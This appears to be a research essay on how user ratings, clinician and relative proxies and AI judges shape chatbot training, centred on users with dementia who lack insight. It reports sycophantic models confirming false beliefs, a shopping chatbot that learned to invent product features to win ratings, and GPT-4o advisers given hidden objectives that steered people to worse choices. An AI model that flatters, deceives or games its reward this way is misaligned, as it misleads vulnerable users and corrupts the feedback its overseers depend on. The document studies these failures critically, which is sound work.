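Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. The most relevant exception is Chatbot Arena, where users clearly favoured agreement even when their moral claims were invalid. These users were rating answers to their own messages, as people do when they click thumbs-up. But the three projects also differed in their instructions, participants and the claims people made, so we can't attribute the whole difference to who was rating.

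### Approval of harms that users don't notice

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is the best evidence of what real users approve of. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the user could come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. They measured how common this was in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

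About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had disempowerment potential. Moderate or severe potential was also more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who use a chatbot mainly for personal advice.

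Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Approval was above average for conversations with disempowerment potential, even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when users had acted against their own values. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and they probably rate unusually good or bad conversations more often.

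The low ratings for those actions partly reflect how the researchers identified them. The AI classifier often relied on expressions of regret, such as a user writing that a message the AI had drafted "wasn't me". Someone who sent a similar message and never regretted it, or never returned to say so, would probably not have counted. The results therefore show that people who know they have been harmed tend to give harmful advice low ratings, but not that people generally do.

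Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs showed no regret. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most kept believing what the AI had confirmed.

This resembles lost insight in dementia. A man who doesn't know that he forgets his pills has no reason to complain about an answer telling him his memory is fine. Likewise, a user who falsely believes he is being followed has no reason to complain about an answer that agrees with him. Their feedback corrects only the errors they notice.

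A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90% of people who don't notice a mistake approve of a reassuring but wrong answer, compared with 10% of those who do notice. If q is the share who notice, the approval rate for the wrong answer is:

0.9 − 0.8q

If a correct but unwelcome answer gets 70% approval, the wrong answer will get more whenever fewer than a quarter of users notice the mistake. If half notice, the wrong answer gets 50%. In a group where only 5% notice because of lost insight, it gets 86%. Collecting more ratings from that group would only give a more precise estimate of its approval of the wrong answer.

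People without dementia may also miss such harm. In an experiment that Jiang and colleagues describe, Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective, which raised the odds that participants would choose an inferior option five- to eightfold. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

### From approval to training

Users' approval affects a model only if developers train on it, directly or through a reward model (also called a preference model). Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model favoured disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained this reward model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

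The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the AI to make a moral judgment for the user, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used the preference model to choose the best answer from increasingly large groups, up to all 32. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, it would have chosen them more often as the groups grew.

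Their frequency barely changed. The preference model therefore did not show the apparent bias in users' thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either. The two results are compatible because the preference model compared answers to the same message, while the thumbs data compared different conversations. An average over 360 prompts could also hide increases on some and decreases on others. The AI model that classified the answers was inconsistent, sometimes classifying the same advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

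OpenAI already used users' thumbs ratings in shaping its models, but its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 gave them a more direct role by adding them as a separate reward signal. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the older signals had kept flattery in check.

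The weights in the Meta experiment show how an extra signal can dilute the existing ones. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added heart reactions at 0.3 in the version that weighted them most heavily. Helpfulness therefore fell from 70% of the total weight to 54%, and safety from 30% to 23%, although neither weight had changed. OpenAI has not said what weights it used, so the size of the effect in GPT-4o is unknown.

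OpenAI's pre-launch tests also missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers focused on tone and style and were not explicitly told to look for flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements after the update was released.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Public evidence doesn't show how far OpenAI or its competitors have done this in 2026, or how much weight they now give to thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn of bad incentives if developers train on such ratings, but they don't say whether Anthropic does.

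Researchers are also developing ways to learn from users who never press a button. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on what people write next. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how much more or less likely each word of its original answer becomes:

signal = log(probability knowing the next message) − log(probability without it)

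Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the extra words become less likely. Training on 14,000 real conversations improved several models' scores on most tests of following instructions and answering well.

The method works when people notice a mistake and mention it. A user who replies "Good, I knew my memory was fine" could reinforce the model's false reassurance. It also can't learn from someone who leaves without replying. About 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations had no follow-up message, so the researchers could not use them.

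### When the model changes the rater

An AI's answer can change what a user believes, and those beliefs then affect the user's next rating. A model could therefore cause the lack of insight that keeps the user from criticizing it. Most of the reward models described earlier don't account for this, because they treat a rater's judgment as already formed before the AI answers.

Sharma and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. Users typically asked the AI to confirm a suspicion, it did, and they built a more elaborate story on that confirmation. Most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on. Some users treated each confirmation as new evidence, although the AI was responding to their own claims.

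Suppose the father really misses 40% of his pills but thinks he misses 25%. Managing without a reminder is worth 1 point to him, and he would lose 5 points if he missed every pill. If m is the share he thinks he misses, going without a reminder is worth:

1 − 5m

At 25%, the result is −0.25, so he prefers the reminder. Suppose a chatbot keeps telling him that his memory seems fine, and each conversation moves his estimate a tenth of the way towards zero. After three conversations he thinks he misses 18%, the result is +0.09, and he prefers to manage without. His memory and wishes haven't changed, but he now gives the reassuring answer a thumbs-up because the chatbot has changed his estimate.

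The numbers are invented, and no study here measured whether a chatbot reduces insight in people with dementia. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how many users held their beliefs before the conversation. They looked at conversations one at a time, so they also couldn't follow a person over months. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the increase could reflect changes in who left ratings or what they discussed.

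Memory and personalisation features could strengthen the loop, because a chatbot can store a user's opinion of their own memory and repeat it later. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles described invented people, not people with dementia.

Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. A single reply telling the father that everybody forgets a pill now and then would look harmless, but giving him the same reply every day for a year might harm him.

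### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the person knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested a quicker version in which raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the conversation. An AI model played the customers of a shopping chatbot. In one condition the customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, and in the other they first learned something about whether their purchase met their needs.

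Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied while their purchases got worse. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked, such as an 8K screen. Liang and colleagues then tried chatbots from both conditions on 200 real people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
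| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they did not show which chatbot led to better decisions. The difference appeared only when buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome separate from what the chatbot told the user. In the pill example, going without a reminder is worth +0.09 by the father's final estimate but −1 at his real rate of missed pills. A simulation based on his account of his memory would contain the same error and predict that he would be fine.

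Delayed feedback would still miss several groups of users. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so those the chatbot had steered away from a suitable product had no reason to lower their ratings. The father is in a similar position if he decides against a reminder, because he may not notice any effect from a missed pill.

Delayed ratings would also miss people who can't remember the advice and people who still believe something false, since the latter may see a bad outcome as further proof of their belief. If the petrified-self theory is right, someone with Alzheimer's may recognise a failure just after it happens and then forget what they learned, so waiting a month could make their rating less informative.

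The users who are harmed most may never give feedback. Suppose bad advice seriously harms 20 out of 100 users, and 16 of those 20 go into hospital or stop using the product. If only the other 84 users give feedback, just 4 of them, or about 5%, will be people who were seriously harmed.

Companies could measure long-term satisfaction by whether users come back, but this has its own bias. Han and colleagues found that a 10-point rise in the percentage of first-day messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta's chatbot in the second week. This measure would also count a lonely person who can't get through the day without a chatbot as a success.

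For people with memory loss, showing them the outcome is therefore likely to work better than waiting. A developer could put a reliable record of missed pills beside the original answer and ask for a new rating right away. If the father still rejects the reminder, the developer can't tell from his rating alone whether he accepts the risk or doesn't believe the record.

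## Clinicians, relatives and AI models as stand-ins for the user

A user who doesn't notice that an answer harmed him can't report it with a thumbs-down. The developer can instead ask a proxy, such as a clinician, a relative or another AI model, to rate the answer. These proxies make their own errors, and a model trained on their ratings can repeat those errors on a huge scale.

### OpenAI's clinicians

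Six months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT that relied heavily on clinicians' judgment. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal answers to users in distress, and some rated answers from different models.

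Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also had an automated grader compare the new version with the previous GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users (estimate) | Fall in undesired answers, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, previous and new GPT-5 |
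|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% (677 answers) | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% (630 answers) | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% (507 answers) | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians' figures are relative, so if 60% of GPT-4o's answers about psychosis were undesired, a 39% fall would still leave about 37% undesired. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

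The weekly shares are tiny, but *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) points out that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users is roughly 1.2 million people. Such rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 85% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 595 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

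The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which kappa takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of answers that clinicians called desirable, and κ depends on that share. If they call half the answers desirable, they will agree by chance 50% of the time, and κ is between 0.42 and 0.54. If they give 70% of answers the same label, chance agreement rises to 58% and κ falls to between 0.31 and 0.45. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair".

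OpenAI asked the clinicians what was desirable rather than what the user would say, so the clinicians took the proxy-proxy perspective. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over people. The model thanks them and adds that it can't replace other people. A clinician could reasonably approve of that answer while expecting the user to dislike it.

Experts and users can differ even about tone. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) studied AI lifestyle advice in a diary app for people who have or had cancer. Nineteen users rated the tone of the advice they received 4.32 out of 5, while six cancer-information specialists rated the tone of a sample 3.73. The study was small, and the specialists mostly rated different answers from the users, but the gap is in the same direction as in dementia research.

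### How far psychiatrists agree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They had practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, but their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.269 overall and ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening.

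Much of this disagreement ran in one direction. Psychiatrists A and C gave different scores in two-thirds of their comparisons, and A scored higher in 78% of those. Random variation around a shared standard would have put that figure at about half. B scored higher than C in 54% of their disagreements, but this split was nearly even only because C was much stricter than B about disclaimers and gave higher scores on the two harm scales.

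The widest gap was on boundaries and disclaimers, where rater A averaged 3.82 and rater C averaged 2.13. C gave 92% of answers a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies, which more discussion could not reconcile. The scale may also have contributed to the disagreement. A score of 2 meant the answer had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. An answer that recommended a psychiatrist but never mentioned being an AI fits neither description. With two separate questions, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed more about what the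 answers contained, though they could still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

The researchers' interpretation of C's harm scores also conflicts with the printed scale, on which 5 means no foreseeable harm. They take the high scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others did. If C followed the scale, C saw the least harm of the three raters, while finding the answers cold and short of disclaimers.

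The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics, though the difference was modest. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from raters who would have scored the same answer differently on another day.

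Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement among raters. Six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three rating each conversation. They scored 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa allows for chance agreement, while the psychiatrists in the other study scored 0.15.

The clinicians at Spring Health received training and ongoing feedback, and they worked from a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The form settled some disputes in advance. For example, it classed a failure to mention being an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so a clinician with C's views would have had to accept that rating. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply the same rules, but not that the rules are good for users.

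Even with the form, all three clinicians agreed on only 75% of judgments. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

### What outside raters can detect

Clinicians can still notice failures that users are unlikely to report. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send, covering delusions, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and structure. In August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Two clinicians rated the 474 answers as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written each one.

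The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times higher for psychotic messages than for ordinary ones with the free version, and about 8.5 times higher with the paid GPT-5 version. Several reports, including Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, present these odds ratios as ratios of likelihood. But if 10% of answers to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, the odds ratios would imply about 74% for psychotic messages to the free version and 49% for the paid one, or roughly seven and five times as many.

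The ordinary messages make the result more convincing, because a clinician who disliked all chatbot answers would mark down both groups, and that bias would cancel in the comparison. A stricter standard for psychotic messages would not cancel, and clinicians could recognise those messages from the text. However, the scoring rule worked in the opposite direction. According to the study's published dataset, when the two clinicians were one point apart, the researchers used the score more favourable to ChatGPT.

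The study tested single messages, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. It also predates OpenAI's October update, and Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) notes that at least two newer versions had appeared by March 2026. The ratings are good evidence of how the tested versions responded to these messages, but they don't show how real users would have rated the answers or what would have happened to those users.

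### Relatives who predict a patient's choice

Hospitals also rely on proxies. When a patient can't make a decision, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. This is the proxy-patient perspective. Researchers can test it by asking people who can still decide for themselves what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, then asking their relatives to guess the answer.

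*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin.

Accuracy seems similar when the imagined illness is dementia or another cognitive impairment. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

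It is less clear whether talking with the patient makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate. But two of the studies in the dementia review found higher accuracy, one among surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient and the other among surrogates who had just listened to the patient talk about their values.

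A high accuracy rate can also conceal very poor prediction. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested whether surrogates in 200 patient-surrogate pairs could predict the patient's decision about tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Only five patients refused it, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates predicted just one of the five refusals.

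A proxy for AI users could presumably have the same weakness. If most users want a pill reminder, a proxy who always chooses the answer recommending one will look accurate but be wrong about everyone who has a good reason to refuse. Developers would need to check how often the proxy gets unusual choices right.

### Predicting choices from data

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a statistical rule might be as accurate. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple one. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise.

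The rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time on the same scenarios. Both figures were higher than the 68% in the earlier review, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many descriptions gave no exact odds of recovery, so the researchers had to decide whether each one sounded hopeful. Still, the rule used no information about the individual patient and was as accurate as relatives who had often known the patient for decades.

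In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what that patient would choose.

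The main objection concerns autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that treatment decisions would reflect what people of the same age, race or income tend to want, rather than the patient's own values. A relative may be able to report that the patient hated hospitals, while the statistical model can only estimate that 70% of similar people refused, and its estimate would be the same for a patient in the other 30%.

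Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing to train a language model, which they call the P4, on the individual's own data. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proponents' 2026 reply to their critics, compares the P4 to a "digital psychological twin" and still describes it as not yet built.

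A personalised model would answer part of the autonomy objection, because its predictions would come from the patient's own words. But years of emails and social media posts may contain nothing about ventilators or resuscitation. The model would then rely on patterns from other people's writing, and its fluent explanation could make a guess about the average person sound like knowledge of the patient. To test the model, researchers would need to compare its predictions with the choices people make while they are still able to decide, as they did with relatives' predictions.

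Families care about more than a predictor's accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a predictor. They wanted surrogates to decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

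### AI judges and users' own choices

Developers often use an AI model as a judge because it can rate thousands of answers cheaply. Most tests of these judges measure how well they reproduce human ratings. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, four AI models rated the same conversations as the clinicians, using the same form. Their agreement with the clinicians' consensus was between 0.77 and 0.82, about as high as the clinicians' agreement with each other.

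Other results are more mixed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared AI ratings of answers to users with psychotic symptoms with a human consensus. A single AI judge matched the consensus slightly better than a panel of AI judges did, but the human raters were not mental health experts. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found AI judges less reliable on safety and relevance than on qualities such as informativeness.

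Few of these results show whether a judge can predict what users would choose. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 59 online workers, who picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked chatbots at least three questions on each. The workers compared two answers side by side in 695 cases, and the researchers asked AI models to predict which one the worker had preferred.

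| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extra training | 53.0% |
| Gemma-4 31B, without extra training | 55.0% |
| Reward models trained on the text and other workers' choices | 55% to 56% |
| Model using mouse and eye movements as well | 64% |

Guessing would score 50%, and with 695 choices the margin of error is nearly 4 points either way. Claude's result is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and Gemma's is only slightly better.

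This may be due as much to the choices as to the judges. The answers came from strong models and covered topics the workers didn't know well, so many workers may have had little reason to prefer either. Nobody showed the workers the same pairs again, so we can't tell how often they would have made the same choice twice. A judge would probably predict their choices more accurately when one answer was clearly worse.

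The mouse and eye movements do show that workers' preferences contained something that the text alone did not reveal. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further through them. The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because the researchers used all the data to select the 50 most useful measurements before testing the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. The user also has to read both answers first, so the method can't predict the reaction to an answer nobody has seen. Someone with dementia might spend a long time on an answer because they had lost their place.

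Chang and colleagues also found a case where an AI judge and people disagreed about whether training had worked. They trained a small model using the text-only reward model's predictions, then had the AI judge and online workers score its answers to 30 questions. After this training, the AI judge's average score rose by 0.47 points, while the workers' fell by 0.41. When the training used mouse and eye movements, both averages rose. Thirty questions is too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who relied on the AI judge alone would have seen the same improvement both times.

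### What a judge learns from proxy labels

An AI judge trained on proxies' ratings can be more accurate than the proxies when the proxies' errors are random. Suppose users would choose answer A on each of 100 similar questions, and proxies predict this correctly 68% of the time, with mistakes scattered evenly. Given enough ratings, the judge learns that proxies usually pick A, and chooses it every time. But if the proxies have the same 68% accuracy because they are always wrong on the 32 questions about medication and right on the rest, the judge learns to be wrong about medication.

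The psychiatrists' ratings show what such an error might look like. A judge trained on C's ratings would learn to mark down almost any answer that didn't mention that the chatbot is an AI, while one trained on the average of A's and C's ratings would learn a compromise that neither psychiatrist holds. A developer who used either judge as a reward model would then train the chatbot towards that judge's standard.

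A judge trained on the proxies' ratings would also repeat mistakes they made because they didn't know enough about the user. One of the psychiatrists in that study said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and may imagine different people. For example, a man's daughter may hand him his pills, but the conversation may not mention her. Clinicians who always preferred the answer recommending a pill reminder would then be wrong about him, and so would the judge.

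Some groups may be missing from the ratings. The three areas in OpenAI's announcement did not include dementia. A judge trained on those ratings might recognise a delusion about aircraft but miss the significance of someone asking the same question four times.

If some proxies gave their own view and others predicted the user's, the judge might favour the pill reminder in one conversation and reassurance in the next, depending on which proxies had rated similar examples.

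AI judges add errors of their own. In the suicide-risk study, they caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians had rated as highly harmful. Running a judge again would rarely reveal a mistake, because each judge's ratings were very consistent across five runs (agreement of 0.92 to 0.98). A second judge may not help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o agreed with each other at 0.87, slightly more than either agreed with the clinicians, which could mean that they shared some errors.

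An automated judge's scores can rise faster than quality if developers train a model on the rules the judge applies. OpenAI used its written guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, non-compliant answers fell by about 89%, from 73% to 8%, whereas clinicians found a fall of 39%. The two figures used different earlier models and different conversations, so they don't prove that the judge was too lenient. To find out, OpenAI would need clinicians and the judge to rate the same answers from the same two models. This would only show whether their ratings matched. Detecting an error they shared would require other evidence, such as users' own choices or a record of what happened to them afterwards.

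## When self-report should take precedence

When a user and a clinician rate the same answer differently, a developer might follow the user's rating because the user may know best what is good for him, or because he may have the right to decide even when he is wrong. Dementia can remove one of these reasons without removing the other.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) drew this distinction in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. On what he called the evidentiary view, we should respect people's decisions because people usually understand their own interests better than anyone else does. Dworkin thought this explanation was incomplete, because we also respect choices that people don't think serve their own interests. We let people smoke even though many of them believe it is bad for them, and we let a patient refuse treatment he needs so that someone else can have it. Dworkin explained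 this with the integrity view, on which people have a right to shape their lives by their own values.

The two reasons apply differently to the things people rate:

| Subject of the rating | Does the person know best? | Does the right to decide apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, such as loneliness | Usually | No, because there is nothing to decide |
| Everyday preferences, such as jokes or news | Usually | Yes, and a bad choice costs little |
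| Facts about abilities, such as memory | Often not, after a loss of insight | No, because a right can't make a belief true |
| High-stakes choices, such as refusing medicine | He may know what he cares about but misjudge the risks | Yes, if he is able to make this decision |

In the Australian care homes, residents under restraint rated their lives lower than other residents did, while staff ratings showed no clear difference between the two groups. Dworkin found it implausible that people with serious dementia know their own interests even roughly as well as doctors do. He may be right about medicines, but his claim is too broad when applied to feelings.

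The right to decide is also limited to a person's own life, which matters for training. If the father turns down a pill reminder, his refusal may settle what his own chatbot should do, but it gives him no authority over what a model tells another man who keeps missing his pills.

### Earlier wishes and present ones

A person's self-reports can conflict. Suppose that soon after his diagnosis, the father told his chatbot to correct him bluntly whenever he was wrong about his memory, but three years later he gives every correction a thumbs-down. A developer can't follow both reports.

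Philosophers have mostly argued about a more extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who prizes her intellect and signs a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music.

Dworkin argued for following the earlier decision. In his example, a Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he needs blood and pleads for it. Dworkin thought doctors should give it to him if his mind is clear, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. But if the accident has left him deranged, and he will recover and be appalled by the transfusion, Dworkin thought that giving him blood would violate his autonomy, although he wants it now.

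He will regret the transfusion in both versions, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin concluded that a new wish cancels an old decision only if the person still has the capacity to run his own life. Someone who has lost that capacity to dementia remains bound by what he decided before, which Dworkin called precedent autonomy. Dworkin accepted that this was austere, since a patient's right to autonomy can then require doctors to refuse life-prolonging care that the patient is pleading for. He allowed that they might have other reasons to give it.

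The example may persuade people partly because the Witness recovers. A person with advanced dementia will not recover and be appalled by what was done, so the only person who can object or approve is the patient as they are now, who wants to live.

Precedent autonomy also covers fewer people than it seems to. Dworkin required that the person actually made a decision anticipating their present circumstances and didn't withdraw it while competent. A daughter's belief that her father was always independent and would have hated reminders isn't such a decision, although it may help show what is good for him now.

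The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser took the opposite side. According to the encyclopedia, she argued in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so whoever decides should look after the patient in front of them. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser added that people tend to overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being, and that many adapt to disabilities better than they expected. The woman who refused a life with dementia may have predicted it badly. Dresser doesn't reject advance instructions altogether, but she wants limits on those that would end the life of someone who is still enjoying it.

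Dworkin's later work contains a reply based on the distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying music, and critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes a life go well. If a sailor wanted his wooden boat preserved, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thought that people can similarly still have an interest in avoiding a life they considered degrading after they have stopped caring about avoiding it.

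In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska challenged Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests or act autonomously. She separated the ability to value something from the ability to act on it. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may care deeply about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks the woman's present values should guide her care and that other people should help her act on them. In this view, her earlier values should take over only when she can no longer value anything.

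Valuing something is more than wanting it. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) lists Jaworska's three marks of valuing: the person thinks she is right to want the thing, her sense of self-worth depends on getting it, and it matters to her for more than the experience it gives her. A man who likes a soothing answer may just be enjoying it, but he is expressing a value if he insists on handling his own pills because he would be ashamed to depend on his daughter.

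Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, objects that Jaworska and Dworkin both treat former values as irrelevant until a person crosses some threshold and then as decisive, and that neither explains well why those values should matter again at that point. One of his cases is Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and happily gives away heirlooms that she once wanted to keep in the family. She still cares about pleasing people, so on Jaworska's view her present outlook is decisive.

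Franklin-Hall would ask whether Ms. Bell can still understand why the heirlooms mattered to her. If she can, she has changed her mind. If she can't, she hasn't rejected the old value, and it still has some bearing on her interests, alongside the pleasure she takes in giving. This test fits the evidence that people lose insight into some subjects and not others. But someone would have to judge what she still understands, and her habit of joking and changing the subject would make that hard.

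None of these philosophers discusses ratings of AI answers. Applied to the father's thumbs-down on corrections, their views seem to imply the following:

| View | Which rating to use |
|---|---|
| Dworkin | His present one while his choices still hang together; later, his earlier instruction, if he gave it with this situation in mind |
| Dresser | His present one, as evidence of whether corrections now help or upset him |
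| Jaworska | His present one if it expresses something he values, such as being treated as capable; others may suggest better ways to achieve it |
| Franklin-Hall | Both, if he can no longer understand why he asked for bluntness |

These views disagree less than they seem to about most ratings. Dworkin thought that present preferences could help show what is in a person's interests, even when that person has serious dementia. All of these views therefore leave room for the father's own report of what amuses or frightens him. They disagree when he once made a considered decision about the thing he is now rating, and few users will have made such a decision.

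Courts have sometimes sided with a patient's earlier wish when life was at stake. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* describes the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends, who in 2016 ended the life of a 74-year-old woman at her earlier written request. The woman could not confirm the request and did not seem to understand what was about to happen. A court acquitted Arends, and the article reports that the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2020. But Walsh writes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that clinicians favour the preferences patients express now, while philosophers have generally favoured the earlier ones.

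### Capacity for one decision at a time

Dworkin thought the right to decide depends on an overall judgment of whether someone can still run his own life, not on whether he can handle a particular problem. English law instead assesses capacity separately for each decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone shows otherwise. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating him as unable to, and an unwise choice alone does not show that he lacks capacity.

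Under section 3 of the Act, the person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Understanding an explanation in simple language or pictures is enough, and so is remembering the information for a short time. The father could therefore have had the capacity to decide about reminders at lunch even if he had forgotten the conversation by the evening.

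Lost insight is a bigger obstacle than forgetting. He might understand everything he is told about his missed pills but be unable to weigh it, because he doesn't believe it describes him. He would then probably lack capacity for this decision but still have it for many others. Whoever decides for him must act in his best interests.

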